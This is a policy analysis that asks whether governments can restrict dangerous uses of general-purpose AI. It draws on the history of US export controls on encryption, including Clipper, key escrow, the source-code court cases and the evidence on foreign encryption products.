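# Can Governments Restrict Dangerous Uses of Widely Available General-Purpose AI? Evidence from Cryptography Controls

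## What would a government be restricting, and at which points could it act?

General-purpose AI is software that can do many kinds of task. The same model can draft a letter, translate a contract, explain a chemistry paper and find a bug in a program, whether or not the user means harm. Governments would like to stop people from doing serious harm with such systems while letting businesses and the public keep using them. One existing body of law they could use is export control, which requires people to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or know-how to foreign places or persons. It developed around dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military (or otherwise dangerous) applications, and AI fits that description well.

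The closest precedent comes from cryptography. Until 2000 the United States used export controls to limit the spread of strong encryption, meaning encryption that nobody can in practice break by trying every key. Encryption software, like an AI model, is useful to nearly everyone and easy to copy. How well the controls worked depends on how one defines success and which users one considers. The lessons for AI also depend on what a government would be restricting.

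### How developers make and deliver a model

Training a model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which developers do on thousands of specialised chips wired together in data centres. These chips supply most of the world's AI compute, the processing power needed to train and run models. During training, a program gives the model a stretch of text with the next word hidden, the model predicts that word, and the program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the right word more likely. After a vast number of rounds, the model predicts well. Developers then turn it into an assistant by training it further on good answers and on problems with checkable solutions.

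SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divides developing a model into four stages: setting its goals, preparing the data, choosing a learning method, and training the weights. Researchers already share most of the basic learning algorithms freely. That leaves four things someone could still withhold: the chips, the data, the developer's private engineering know-how, and the finished weights.

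A trained model's weights are stored as a file, and anyone with the file and enough compute can run the model. A thief who copies the file gets the result of the training without paying for it. Running a model also takes far less compute than training one, so controls on large training runs do little to restrict the use of models that already exist.

Developers deliver models in two ways. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights, and users send questions over the internet to computers that the developer owns or rents. The developer can therefore log a question, decline to answer it, or close the user's account. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. After that, the developer cannot see how people use their copies or take the copies back.

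### One system for the attacker and the defender

Suppose a user pastes in the code of a web server and asks a model to find any mistake that would let an outsider take control of the machine. The user could be the programmer who maintains the server and wants to fix the mistake, or an attacker who wants to break in. Both can send the same request and get the same answer, and the text may not reveal who is asking or what they will do next. A request for a working attack on a named company's live system is harder to explain innocently, though companies do hire testers to attack their systems this way.

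A government that takes an AI capability away from everyone also takes it from defenders and from the many people who are neither attackers nor defenders. A quarter of US business establishments use AI and another 28.2 per cent expect to within six months, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had more than a billion active users by the end of July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). SIPRI concludes that export controls cannot cover every transfer of widely applicable models and training data without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. Governments therefore need some way to identify the dangerous cases, and what officials can know varies a good deal between the points at which they could act.

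### Five points of action

The earliest point at which a government can act is the sale of chips. It can require a licence before a seller ships them, and its officials can then learn who bought how many and where they went, but they cannot tell from a shipment what the buyer will compute. The same processors can train a weapons-design model or a film-recommendation system. Chips do have the advantage of being physical. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compared the governance of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concluded that non-physical assets are far harder to govern than physical ones. Effective regimes tend to concentrate on physical assets, with rules about information as a necessary supplement.

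A government might next restrict the weights, by forbidding a developer to publish the file, or to send it abroad without a licence. Officials can see when a file is published and can inspect the developer's security, but they cannot see a private copy crossing a network or count the copies afterwards. SIPRI says that because transfers of software and data in general are intangible, authorities have to rely on investigative methods, such as audits with digital forensics, to detect and prove a violation.

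If the developer keeps the model's weights private, a government can regulate access to the hosted model. It can require the developer to check customers' identities or block access from certain countries. The developer can see each customer's account, payment details, apparent location and the text of every request, and can pass this information on. But it cannot be sure who is using a borrowed account or what customers do with the answers. For example, a customer can practise distillation, which means collecting a large number of answers and training another model on them to reproduce the original's abilities.

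A government can also restrict what a model will do. A capability control is a rule or safeguard that stops a model from giving certain kinds of help, either to everyone or to unvetted users. Testers can observe only how the model responds to the requests they think to try, and they cannot learn a future user's purpose by testing the model. Users of an open-weight model may also be able to remove the safeguard by training the model further.

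The last point is the harmful act itself. Use controls, such as laws against breaking into computers, target the act or the person doing it rather than the tool. Investigators have a victim, some damage and often evidence to follow, but they usually see little of the preparation and may arrive after the harm is done. That may be tolerable for theft, because courts can punish the thief and insurers can pay the victim, but it is not tolerable for an engineered epidemic.

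Acting earlier generally means restricting more people who intend no harm. A rule on chips takes effect early but falls on many such buyers, while a prosecution leaves ordinary users alone but comes late. A government can act at more than one point, and a failure at one may matter less if the control at another still works.

### The basic law of export control

The United States keeps two main lists of items that may need an export licence. The State Department licenses munitions, which are on the Munitions List. According to Casey's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, the Commerce Department licenses dual-use goods and technologies, along with some defence articles. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this work and keeps the Commerce Control List, which is part of the Export Administration Regulations. BIS also chairs a review process that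 includes Defense, State and Energy, and the current authority for dual-use controls comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (Congressional Research Service, 2020).

Which list an item stands on can decide whether a company bothers to sell it abroad. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a committee report from the American science academies, compared the lists as they worked at the time:

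| | Munitions List | Commerce Control List |
|---|---|---|
| What puts an item on the list | Inherently military character, by broad category | Measured performance |
| Time allowed for a decision | As long as State needs | 120 days |
| Grounds for refusing a licence | Very general, such as the national interest | Specific, such as likely diversion to a barred country |
| Equivalent products on sale abroad | State may disregard them | Commerce must consider them |
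| Appeal to a judge | No | Yes |

In the mid-1990s, strong encryption was on the US Munitions List, while products with short keys could generally move to the Commerce Department's list. The Commerce Department also controls exports of AI chips.

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on more than the item's place on the Commerce list. A Commerce Department guide, reproduced by the marine insurer Steamship Mutual, names four things that can trigger the requirement: the item, where it is going, who will use it, and what they will use it for. The last two matter for AI because they let the law restrict a use or a user without banning the product. Countries also have catch-all controls, which according to SIPRI can cover unlisted software and technology bound for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo.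 But export rules have a large gap, because they generally exempt software and information in the public domain. A developer might therefore need a licence to send a model privately to one foreign customer but not to publish the same file to the whole world.

BIS's current regulation, *§ 734.13 Export*, treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export". Source code is the text that programmers write. The regulation leaves out object code, the version that a machine runs. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology counts as a release, and so does discussing the technology with them. An engineer in California who explains a controlled design to a foreign colleague on a work visa has exported it under these rules, even if nothing leaves the country. AI laboratories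 employ people from all over the world, so a licence rule aimed at foreign rivals could first affect the developer's own staff.

The Commerce Department can act faster than by writing a new rule if it sends a company an is-informed letter. The letter tells that company that it now needs a licence for a named item, even if the item was not previously controlled. Export Compliance Daily (2023) describes how the department sent such letters to chip companies in 2022, before the October rule that restricted chip exports to China. A lawyer quoted in the article objected that the items in these letters do not appear on the control list and that companies are treated unequally. A competitor with a similar product may have received no letter, and may not know that one exists.

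### Encryption and key length

The cryptography rules depended on the length of the encryption key, the string of ones and zeros used to scramble a message. Someone with the key can unscramble the message at once, but someone without it who finds no flaw in the method has to try one key after another until readable text comes out. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work.

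Take a computer that tries a million keys a second. There are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible 40-bit keys, and the machine gets through all of them in 1.1 million seconds, which is about 13 days. There are 2⁵⁶, or about 72,000 trillion, possible 56-bit keys. The same machine needs about 2,300 years. Sixteen more bits have multiplied the work by 65,536, and the person sending the message hardly notices the difference. (On average the right key turns up halfway through the search, so an attacker can expect to wait half as long in each case.)

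A million keys a second was a realistic speed in the mid-1990s. The National Research Council records that in January 1996 an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a 40-bit message in eight days, using a single $83,000 graphics computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second. Export rules at the time treated encryption with keys longer than 40 bits as strong.

Such a line moves as computers get faster, and it also depends on how much money the searcher has. A machine a million times faster would finish the 56-bit search in about 20 hours. A thousand of the original machines working together would need a little over two years, so the search is beyond a student but perhaps feasible for an intelligence agency.

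### What it means for a control to work

People who argue about whether export controls "work" often mean different things by the word. A control can have at least four effects. The first is denial, where the target never gets the item or anything equivalent. The second is delay, where the target gets it later than it otherwise would. Third, a control can make the item harder to get, so that the target pays more, needs more skill, settles for something worse or runs a greater risk of arrest. Fourth, it can give the government information, because companies that want a licence have to explain what they make and who is buying it.

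After talking to senior officials, the National Research Council's committee found that the cryptography controls were mainly meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence what companies developed. Preventing that spread altogether was not a main purpose, and senior intelligence officials recognised that their ability to intercept communications would shrink in the long run whatever they did. Critics who cite a strong foreign encryption program as proof that the controls failed are therefore judging them against a goal that the officials managing them had not set.

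Still, delay is an easy standard for officials to meet, since almost any obstacle delays somebody. It is meaningful only if they specify how long the delay should last and what the government will do with the time. For AI, the useful measure is lead time, the period between a capability first appearing in a restricted model and becoming available without restriction. Leakage shortens lead time. It is any route by which the controlled item, or an equivalent, reaches the people the government wanted to keep it from, including smuggling and a foreign company's independent invention of the same thing.

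How well controls work also depends on whom they target. Major states have engineers, money and spies, and can often build what controls stop them from buying. The committee observed that major powers tended to use home-grown cryptography, which controls on American products could not prevent. A state is more vulnerable to controls on something it needs but cannot make, such as an advanced chip.

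Small, determined groups, such as criminal gangs or terrorist cells, cannot train a leading model, so they have to find a leak. They need only one, but a control may still hinder them considerably, because looking for a leak takes skill and exposes the group to informers and police.

Casual users mostly use whatever tools are readily available. A warning, a refusal or an identity check will deter many of them, including some who would have done harm on impulse. They are the easiest group to influence, but they are also the public whose ordinary use the government wants to protect. A restriction can burden them and miss its intended target. For example, a limit on the encryption in mass-market software weakens the protection of a shopkeeper abroad who runs the program unmodified, but has no effect on a foreign ministry with its own mathematicians.

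## How did the United States control cryptography, and why did it loosen the controls?

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious work on cryptography and kept it secret. In the United States, most of this work was done by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and tries to decipher foreign communications. Export controls on encryption drew little protest because it had few customers besides soldiers, diplomats and a few banks.

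### The NSA and the universities

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography. In older systems the sender and receiver share a secret key, so they have to meet or trust a courier before they can write to each other safely. In a public-key system everyone has a pair of keys. Anyone can scramble a message with the receiver's public key, which the receiver can publish, but only the matching private key can unscramble it. This lets strangers, such as a customer and an online shop, exchange secrets.

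A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found a practical method, now called RSA. In a toy version, the receiver multiplies the prime numbers 3 and 11 to get 33, publishes the pair 3 and 33 as the public key, and keeps the pair 7 and 33 as the private key. To send the number 4, the sender works out 4³, which is 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver works out 31⁷, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. An eavesdropper who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the 7. Splitting 33 is easy, but splitting the product of two primes of a hundred digits each was far beyond the computers of the 1970s. The whole method is simple enough for a mathematician to memorize and carry across a border.

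The NSA had already tried to control academic research on cryptography. According to Altman and McGlone's *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls*, the agency tried in 1975 to stop all federal grants for work on cryptology. In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the engineering society that had published Diffie and Hellman's paper, warning that authors who spread such work abroad might be breaking the arms-export rules. The NSA said Meyer had acted alone. The next year the government put a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's patent application for an encryption device, then lifted it after protests. By the early 1980s the NSA had settled for asking authors to send it their papers before publication, and authors could refuse.

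By then the ideas were public, but the government could still slow the work of turning them into products that people with no mathematical training could use.

### How the licences worked

Until 1983, an American company needed a separate State Department licence for every export of encryption. Altman and McGlone report that the department relied almost entirely on the NSA to decide which products needed a licence and on what terms to grant one. American law did not restrict the sale or use of encryption at home, so the NSA could limit what people overseas used only through export controls.

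Officials could influence what companies made without refusing anyone a licence. The National Research Council found that the NSA usually dealt with a formal application within a few weeks, but by then the company had already been through long talks about how to change its product to get it approved. Companies counted those talks as part of the delay, and some dropped the product.

During the 1980s and early 1990s the government made exceptions. In the best-known one, it agreed in 1992 with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, to move mass-market programs with 40-bit keys to the Commerce Department's list. A program had to use RC2 or RC4, two encryption methods owned by RSA Data Security, and it had to prevent users from changing the method or lengthening the key. The State Department sent the program's maker test data and a key, the maker encrypted the data with the program,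 and the department checked the result. After that, the product needed no further government review. The committee looked for an analysis behind the choice of 40 bits, found none, and thought the number was most likely a political compromise.

Other exceptions depended on the purpose of the encryption. Software for banking and other financial transactions could use keys of any length, because officials accepted that the financial system needed strong protection and banks were then the main customers. Products that only checked a user's identity, or showed whether someone had altered a message, could also be as strong as the maker liked, since they hid nothing from an eavesdropper. This second exception did not always help in practice. Kerberos, a system for checking users' identities, also contained a little code for encrypting messages, so most sites that distributed it removed all the cryptographic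 code to stay out of trouble, including the part the identity checks needed.

Everything else went through case-by-case review. If a company in 1995 wanted to export a program that encrypted files with 56-bit keys, State would often license it for a foreign bank's internal messages or for an American manufacturer's overseas office. A French manufacturer was a harder case, and if Americans owned part of it, the seller could not find out in advance whether State would treat it as American-controlled. No regulation set out these informal preferences.

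The State Department did not have to explain a refusal, and sometimes it was legally barred from doing so because the reasons were classified. Officials told one firm that permission to use its own software with its foreign offices would be a "rubber stamp", but more than a year later the firm was still waiting. The State Department and the NSA also claimed control over programs that contained no encryption but had an interface for adding it.

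The United States enforced its controls abroad through a clause that exporters had to put in their sales contracts, which barred the foreign buyer from passing the product on. If the buyer broke the clause, the American government could prosecute in its own courts, seize any assets the buyer had in the United States, or cut off further exports. Officials used these remedies, though the committee called them cumbersome, uncertain and slow.

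The export controls were easier to apply to physical equipment than to files. If an American posted a program on an American website and someone in Norway downloaded it, the committee could find no formal answer as to which of them had exported it, or when. In a nonbinding 1994 letter, the State Department suggested that posting was acceptable if the site admitted only computers in the United States and Canada. Otherwise, the owner could keep the program in a directory whose name changed every few minutes, next to a notice that it was for those two countries only.

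### Clipper and the offer of longer keys

By 1993 the Clinton administration thought it had three choices. It could let strong encryption spread and lose the ability to wiretap, push everyone towards weak encryption, or promote strong encryption in which someone other than the user holds a copy of the decryption key for authorised government access. It chose the third, which is called key escrow. On 16 April the White House announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls, as part of "a voluntary program" (quoted by the American policy committee of a computing society, USACM, 1994).

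According to the National Research Council, each Clipper chip had its own permanent key, which the government split in two at the factory, leaving one half with the Commerce Department and the other with the Treasury. The telephones used a new temporary key for each call. The chip encrypted this temporary key with its permanent key and sent the result alongside the conversation, together with its serial number. A police officer with a wiretap order could read the serial number, take it and the order to both departments to get the two halves of the permanent key, and use them to recover the temporary key and listen to both sides of the call. The call was well protected from everyone else. Clipper's 80-bit keys had 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as many possibilities as the 56-bit keys of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's existing public standard.

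Almost nobody outside the government wanted the Clipper chip. By early 1996 AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 secure telephone units, but only some of its four models contained the chip. Government customers bought most of the Clipper-only units, and AT&T's sales literature did not feature the technology. The scheme was voluntary, so a drug dealer worried about wiretaps could buy another model. Foreign governments were very unlikely to buy a telephone whose keys were held in Washington. The encryption method was secret, so customers had to trust a few experts with security clearances who had examined it in a limited time.

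The administration then used the export rules to make escrow attractive. In August 1995 it proposed to let companies export software with 64-bit keys on the same easy terms as 40-bit software if approved agents held the keys. Under the draft conditions, the product could not work until the user had deposited the key, and it could not exchange encrypted messages with any product that lacked escrow. The American government, or a foreign government that had signed an agreement with it, had to certify the agents.

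In October 1996 the government made a better offer, called "key recovery". Companies could export products with keys of any length if the products had a recovery feature. A company that submitted a plan to develop such products could also export 56-bit products without the feature for two years. IBM, Apple, Hewlett-Packard and others formed a coalition to work on key recovery. There was some demand for it, because a company may want to read the files of an employee who has left or lost a key. But a company has little reason to keep a spare key to a telephone call that has ended, and Altman and McGlone report that makers of voice products had no interest in building in a recovery feature. They also ask whether an American company would buy software whose keys the French government might obtain. Few buyers would, and French customers had the same objection to products whose keys the American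 government might obtain.

Key escrow could work only if ordinary users preferred products with a spare key, or if other governments stopped them from buying anything else. Neither happened. In 1997 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich industrial countries, agreed guidelines on cryptography that left each country to decide on access to keys.

### A book, a diskette and the First Amendment

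The government struggled to enforce the rules against individuals who gave software away. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their e-mail. Copies soon spread over the internet and abroad. Federal prosecutors spent about three years investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why, so no court had to decide whether putting a program on the internet was an export. The investigation may still have frightened other programmers, since few could afford three years of legal fees.

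Philip Karn, an engineer, tested the rules more deliberately. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several encryption methods. The department answered within three weeks that the book was not subject to its controls. When Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code, the department ruled that it was a defence article, in the same legal category as body armour and military radar. It upheld the ruling in two internal appeals.

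Karn sued and lost in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (*Karn v. US Dept. of State*, 1996). Judge Charles Richey held that the arms-export statute barred any review of the State Department's decision to put the diskette on the list. He did consider the free-speech claim, assuming for the sake of argument that source code is speech, but ruled for the government because it was trying to stop foreigners from hiding their messages, regardless of what ideas the code expressed. When Karn objected that the same methods were already available overseas, Richey replied, "The Court will not scrutinize the President's foreign policy decision."

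The court also defended treating the book and the diskette differently. Someone with the book has to type in or scan the code, which Karn had conceded takes more time and effort. The distinction was absurd if the government aimed to deny access to encryption, but it made a little sense if the aim was to make access harder. The added difficulty was small, though. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of a new version of PGP and published it there as a working program. According to the government's later brief in *Karn v. U.S. Department of State*, the appeals court sent the case back that same year, after the export policy changed during the appeal.

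Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, had more success challenging the export rules. The rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which condense data into a short code from which nobody can recover the original. Bernstein wrote Snuffle, a program less than four printed pages long that turned any suitable hash function into an encryption system, partly as a joke about the regulations. The State Department told him that he needed an arms-export licence to publish the program, the academic paper about it or even a set of instructions in English. It dropped the requirement for the paper after he sued.

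District Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code was speech and struck down the State Department's licensing rules. When the Commerce Department took over the licensing, she struck down its rules too. The Ninth Circuit upheld her decision by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, reasoned that cryptographers use source code as economists use graphs, to express ideas exactly. A rule that makes them get permission before publishing is therefore a prior restraint, the kind of censorship that American courts tolerate least. Such a rule can survive only if officials must decide quickly, the applicant can get prompt review by a judge, and the censor bears the burden of justifying the ban in court. Commerce's rules failed this test because, although Commerce had to settle an application or refer it to the President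 within 90 days, the President had no deadline, and a rejected applicant could not go to court.

T.G. Nelson dissented, arguing that exporting encryption code was closer to shipping a machine than to speaking, because most people who download the code use it to hide their messages and never read it. Nelson would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to an academic, while leaving them in force for everyone else. Nelson's account of how people use encryption software seems the stronger one, but it does not answer Fletcher's point that the licensing rules also applied to academics and gave officials no clear standard for refusing a license.

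The victory lasted less than five months. In September, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in a brief order, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government issued new export rules before the rehearing took place, and in 2003 a judge dismissed the rest of the suit because the government no longer posed a concrete threat to Bernstein.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. The Commerce Department ruled that four of the five programs needed an export licence, and that a chapter of his textbook could be exported in print but might need a licence in electronic form. A trial judge sided with the government. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), holding that the First Amendment protects source code. The court added that national security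 can outweigh free speech, but that the evidence did not yet show whether it did in this case. Because the rules had changed since the trial, it sent the case back to the lower court to reconsider.

*Junger* is thus the appeals ruling that survived, and it established only that the government must justify restricting source code. No surviving appeals ruling decided whether the danger to intelligence work was sufficient justification. The judges also ruled only on source code, which people can read, so the cases offer courts limited guidance on model weights.

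### The loosening, 1996 to 2000

In May 1996 the National Research Council's committee advised the government to relax the controls gradually but not abolish them. The summary, from the National Academies Press, recommends making products with 56-bit DES easily exportable, provided that companies give the government full technical specifications. Keeping some controls on stronger products would "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adjust. Thirteen of the sixteen members had security clearances, and they concluded that the public could debate the policy reasonably well without classified information. This conclusion undercut officials' familiar reply that critics would think differently if they knew what the agencies knew.

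At the end of 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's control list to the Commerce Department's. Companies had wanted this for years because Commerce's rules were generally less strict, but they benefited little. The new regulations denied encryption the usual exemptions for software that was publicly available, came out of basic research, or was already on sale abroad. The NSA kept its influence, and the Justice Department and the FBI gained a say in licensing for the first time, which brought police concerns about encryption at home into a process meant for foreign threats.

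The loosening came through later rule changes, which raised the permitted key length or removed a condition:

| In force from | What companies could export without individual licences | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys | An approved encryption method |
| January 1997 | 56-bit products | A plan to develop key recovery |
| End of 1998 | 56-bit products | One technical review |
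| January 2000 | Products of any key length, for non-government customers | One technical review, and reports on some sales |

At the end of 1998, the United States stopped demanding key recovery from exporters of 56-bit products. It also let companies sell stronger products to insurers, medical organisations and online merchants in many countries.

That December the United States also got its allies to change their controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries, 33 at the time, that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods and control them under their own laws. The members stopped controlling encryption with keys of up to 56 bits, or 64 bits in mass-market products. Their list had previously exempted mass-market software of any key length, so the new limit tightened controls in countries that had used the exemption. American officials had pressed for the limit because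 it would put foreign companies under restrictions more like those on their American competitors. The members dropped the 64-bit limit two years later.

Meanwhile, European governments were losing interest in restricting encryption. France, which had long controlled even its domestic use, announced in January 1999 that people could freely use keys of up to 128 bits. In June, Germany declared that it would not restrict domestic use and that it wanted its encryption industry to grow. In 2000 the European Union let companies ship most encryption products between member states without a licence, and to ten close trading partners under a general permit.

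In September 1999 the White House announced that it would drop key-length limits for most commercial exports, and Commerce published the rules on 14 January 2000. After one technical review, companies could now sell encryption of any strength to businesses and individuals nearly everywhere, and could sell retail products to foreign governments too. Authors could post publicly available source code on the internet if they told Commerce where to find it. Exports to embargoed countries remained prohibited. As the Sixth Circuit noted that April, most encryption software in electronic form still needed a licence unless an exception applied, but the exceptions now covered most of the trade. In October Commerce matched the European Union's move by letting companies ship to the Union and eight other countries as soon as they had requested a review.

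Encryption remains on the Commerce Control List. Makers of ordinary consumer products can mostly classify these themselves and send Commerce a yearly report. More sensitive items, such as some network equipment and tools for breaking encryption, still need a review, and some sales to foreign governments need a licence. Since 2021, people who publish encryption source code have had to notify the government only if the code uses non-standard cryptography. The government gave up nearly all its power to delay commercial encryption, but it still collects some of the information it used to get through licensing.

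### Why the government gave way

Software and computer companies lobbied hard against the controls, arguing mainly that the controls cost them sales. The Software Publishers Association cited a survey that put known losses in 1993 at $160 million. The Business Software Alliance said $6–9 billion of revenue was at risk. A group of chief executives from computer makers estimated that by 2000 the industry would have $3–6 billion a year at risk in cryptographic products, and another $30–60 billion in the computer systems sold with them. These estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

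The National Research Council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. A foreign customer who never invites an American company to bid leaves no record, and price may have been the reason. If a customer rejects a spreadsheet program because its encryption is weak, one can count the loss as the price of the whole program or as the small part of its value that encryption adds. National security officials thought the industry's numbers were much too high. The council's committee did accept that the market was worth at least a few hundred million dollars a year, and expected it to grow.

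The companies' better argument was that a few years of weak American products could give foreign competitors a market for much longer, because replacing a program is expensive once a firm has built its work around it. Marketing data for Lotus Notes, an office program with built-in encryption, suggested that once about 200 people in a company used it, it tended to spread through the whole company. The fear of losing markets this way helped win bipartisan support for three bills in 1996 that would have eased the controls. Congress passed none of them, so lobbying put pressure on the administration but didn't compel it to act.

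In 1996 foreign competition was still mostly a future threat. A study that January by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that American companies dominated the market and that no general-purpose foreign software had encryption built in. But Altman and McGlone mention several warning signs: a British-based group offering web-server software with 128-bit encryption, Japan's NTT preparing to export strong encryption chips, and RSA Data Security's plan to produce full-strength software in China. An American company could also, apparently legally, sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, who would add the encryption and resell it. Foreign supply made the controls look less worthwhile every year. It does not explain why the United States loosened them in January 2000, before the European Union's rules took effect, though it accounts well for the further loosening that October.

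Public demonstrations of key-breaking discredited particular limits on key length. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used about 120 workstations and a few larger machines to break a 40-bit message from Netscape's web browser in eight days. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, showed a machine that had cost less than $250,000 and found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours. Two months later the administration announced that it would lift controls on 56-bit exports, but sellers could no longer credibly tell foreign customers that exportable products were safe from a well-funded thief. The government could have raised the limit again, to 64 or 80 bits, but in 2000 it abandoned limits for most trade.

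The White House announced the looser controls four months after the Ninth Circuit ruled against the government and two weeks before the court withdrew that ruling. The government had good reason to avoid a final defeat, and the lawsuits plausibly led it to treat published source code more leniently, a change that earned software exporters little. The lawsuits explain the rest of the loosening less well, because neither Bernstein nor Junger was selling anything. Even if the government had lost both cases, it could have exempted academics and still required companies like Microsoft to get export licenses.

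Online commerce is the explanation that best fits the record. Officials had exempted banks early on, because money transfers needed strong protection and few others were asking for it. Once shops and their customers sent payments over the internet, the same reasoning applied to them. In 1995 the government licensed a product for online payments but let it use strong encryption on only a small part of each message. By 1998 it was exempting online merchants as a class, along with insurers and medical organisations. But people use the same web browser to pay a shop, write to a doctor or plan a crime, so continuing to add approved trades would eventually have meant approving the browser for everyone. The government had planned to use key escrow to let everyone have strong encryption while keeping access for itself, but by 1999 it had not won the customers or the foreign government support it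 needed to make that work.

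## Did the controls slow the spread of strong encryption, and what did they cost?

People who oppose restrictions on software often cite the cryptography controls as a plain failure. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) write in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* that restricting exports of these products "did nothing to reduce their availability around the world" and put American companies at a disadvantage. The main evidence for this view is a series of product lists that researchers compiled from 1993 onwards. The lists are good evidence that foreigners could get encryption without an American licence, but much weaker evidence about how many used it.

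### Counting products

Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, started the best-known list of encryption products and had found 1,181 worldwide by the end of March 1996. *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of the National Research Council's cryptography report, notes that the company had brochures for more than 800 products but had obtained copies of fewer than a tenth of them. A brochure does not prove that customers could buy the product or that it worked as described.

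The committee read some of the brochures and manuals and found that the makers had described serious weaknesses in their own products. One British product let the user choose a key of a single character, though the manual recommended at least six. The product accepted only letters and digits and ignored case, so six characters gave 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possible keys. A computer that tries a million keys a second can try them all in 36 minutes. An Israeli product accepted a key with no characters at all.

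American products were not clearly better than foreign ones. A magazine reviewer who knew programming but not cryptography tested the encryption in eight popular American programs, and within two hours had opened files protected by four of them. A count of products therefore overstates how much strong encryption was on sale, both in the United States and abroad.

A January 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA covered fewer products but tested them. Reinsch (1996), then under secretary of commerce, described its methods to the Senate in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy*. Officials bought 28 foreign encryption programs for NSA codebreakers to examine, and staff at 31 embassies reported on local demand. The department also sent a questionnaire to about 200 American firms, but only 36 replied. The study found that no foreign general-purpose software, such as a word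 processor, had encryption built in. Reinsch told the Senate, a little more cautiously, that American firms had "few viable foreign competitors". Foreign companies did compete in specialised security products, mostly in their home markets.

Some of the 28 programs were weaker than their makers advertised, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Releases Study on the International Market for Encryption Software* (1996). Customers could not tell, and sometimes chose them over American products with openly short keys. These customers avoided the American controls but did not get strong encryption. The sample was small, and the NSA had an interest in this result because it largely ran the controls, but it had tested the programs itself.

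The supply of foreign encryption products kept growing. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) updated the Trusted Information Systems list and counted 805 foreign products from 35 countries, up from 656 eighteen months earlier. The researchers found the extra 149 in three weeks, mostly by searching the web. At least 167 of the 805 used methods stronger than DES. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the controls, partly funded the study, but the list names each product, so anyone could check it.

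The report's descriptions of individual companies are more informative than its total. Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994, entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. An advisory committee to the Commerce Department, quoted by Hoffman and colleagues, put Brokat's share of the European internet-banking market at 50 per cent in 1998, and said that encryption brought in a tenth or less of its revenue. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold an add-on that sent a weak browser's traffic through its own 128-bit encryption. A European bank that wanted strong encryption could therefore buy it, and could even add it to an American browser.

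By 2016, Schneier and colleagues could find only 546 foreign encryption products, among 865 worldwide. Their survey and the list Trusted Information Systems made twenty years earlier can't show whether foreign makers lost their opportunity once American companies could export freely, because both lists are incomplete and very few products appear on both. The 2016 survey is better evidence for its own main point, that anyone who distrusts one country's encryption can now easily switch to another's. Schneier and colleagues judged quality from marketing material, as Trusted Information Systems had largely done.

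### Why a few large vendors mattered

The National Research Council concluded that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of cryptography around the world. It reasoned that American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, the rules limited the encryption they could sell abroad, and very few foreign companies offered everyday software with encryption built in. When American companies left strong encryption out of a product, foreign customers therefore mostly went without it.

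Most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser or spreadsheet. A separate encryption program adds a step to every message, and the recipient needs a compatible program too. The committee thought that probably hundreds of thousands of people had the skill to download encryption from the internet. But large companies bought most business software, and they were unlikely to trust a free program with no established vendor to support it. So if officials persuaded a few American firms to ship 40-bit keys, they could weaken the encryption of millions of people who had never heard of the rule.

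For the same reason, the controls did little to stop a determined user. Major powers built their own systems. Others could buy from a foreign specialist, write their own program, download one or pirate an American one. A single copy taken abroad could be copied any number of times. The committee remarked that the rogue states whose messages American intelligence most wanted to read were also the least likely to have qualms about piracy.

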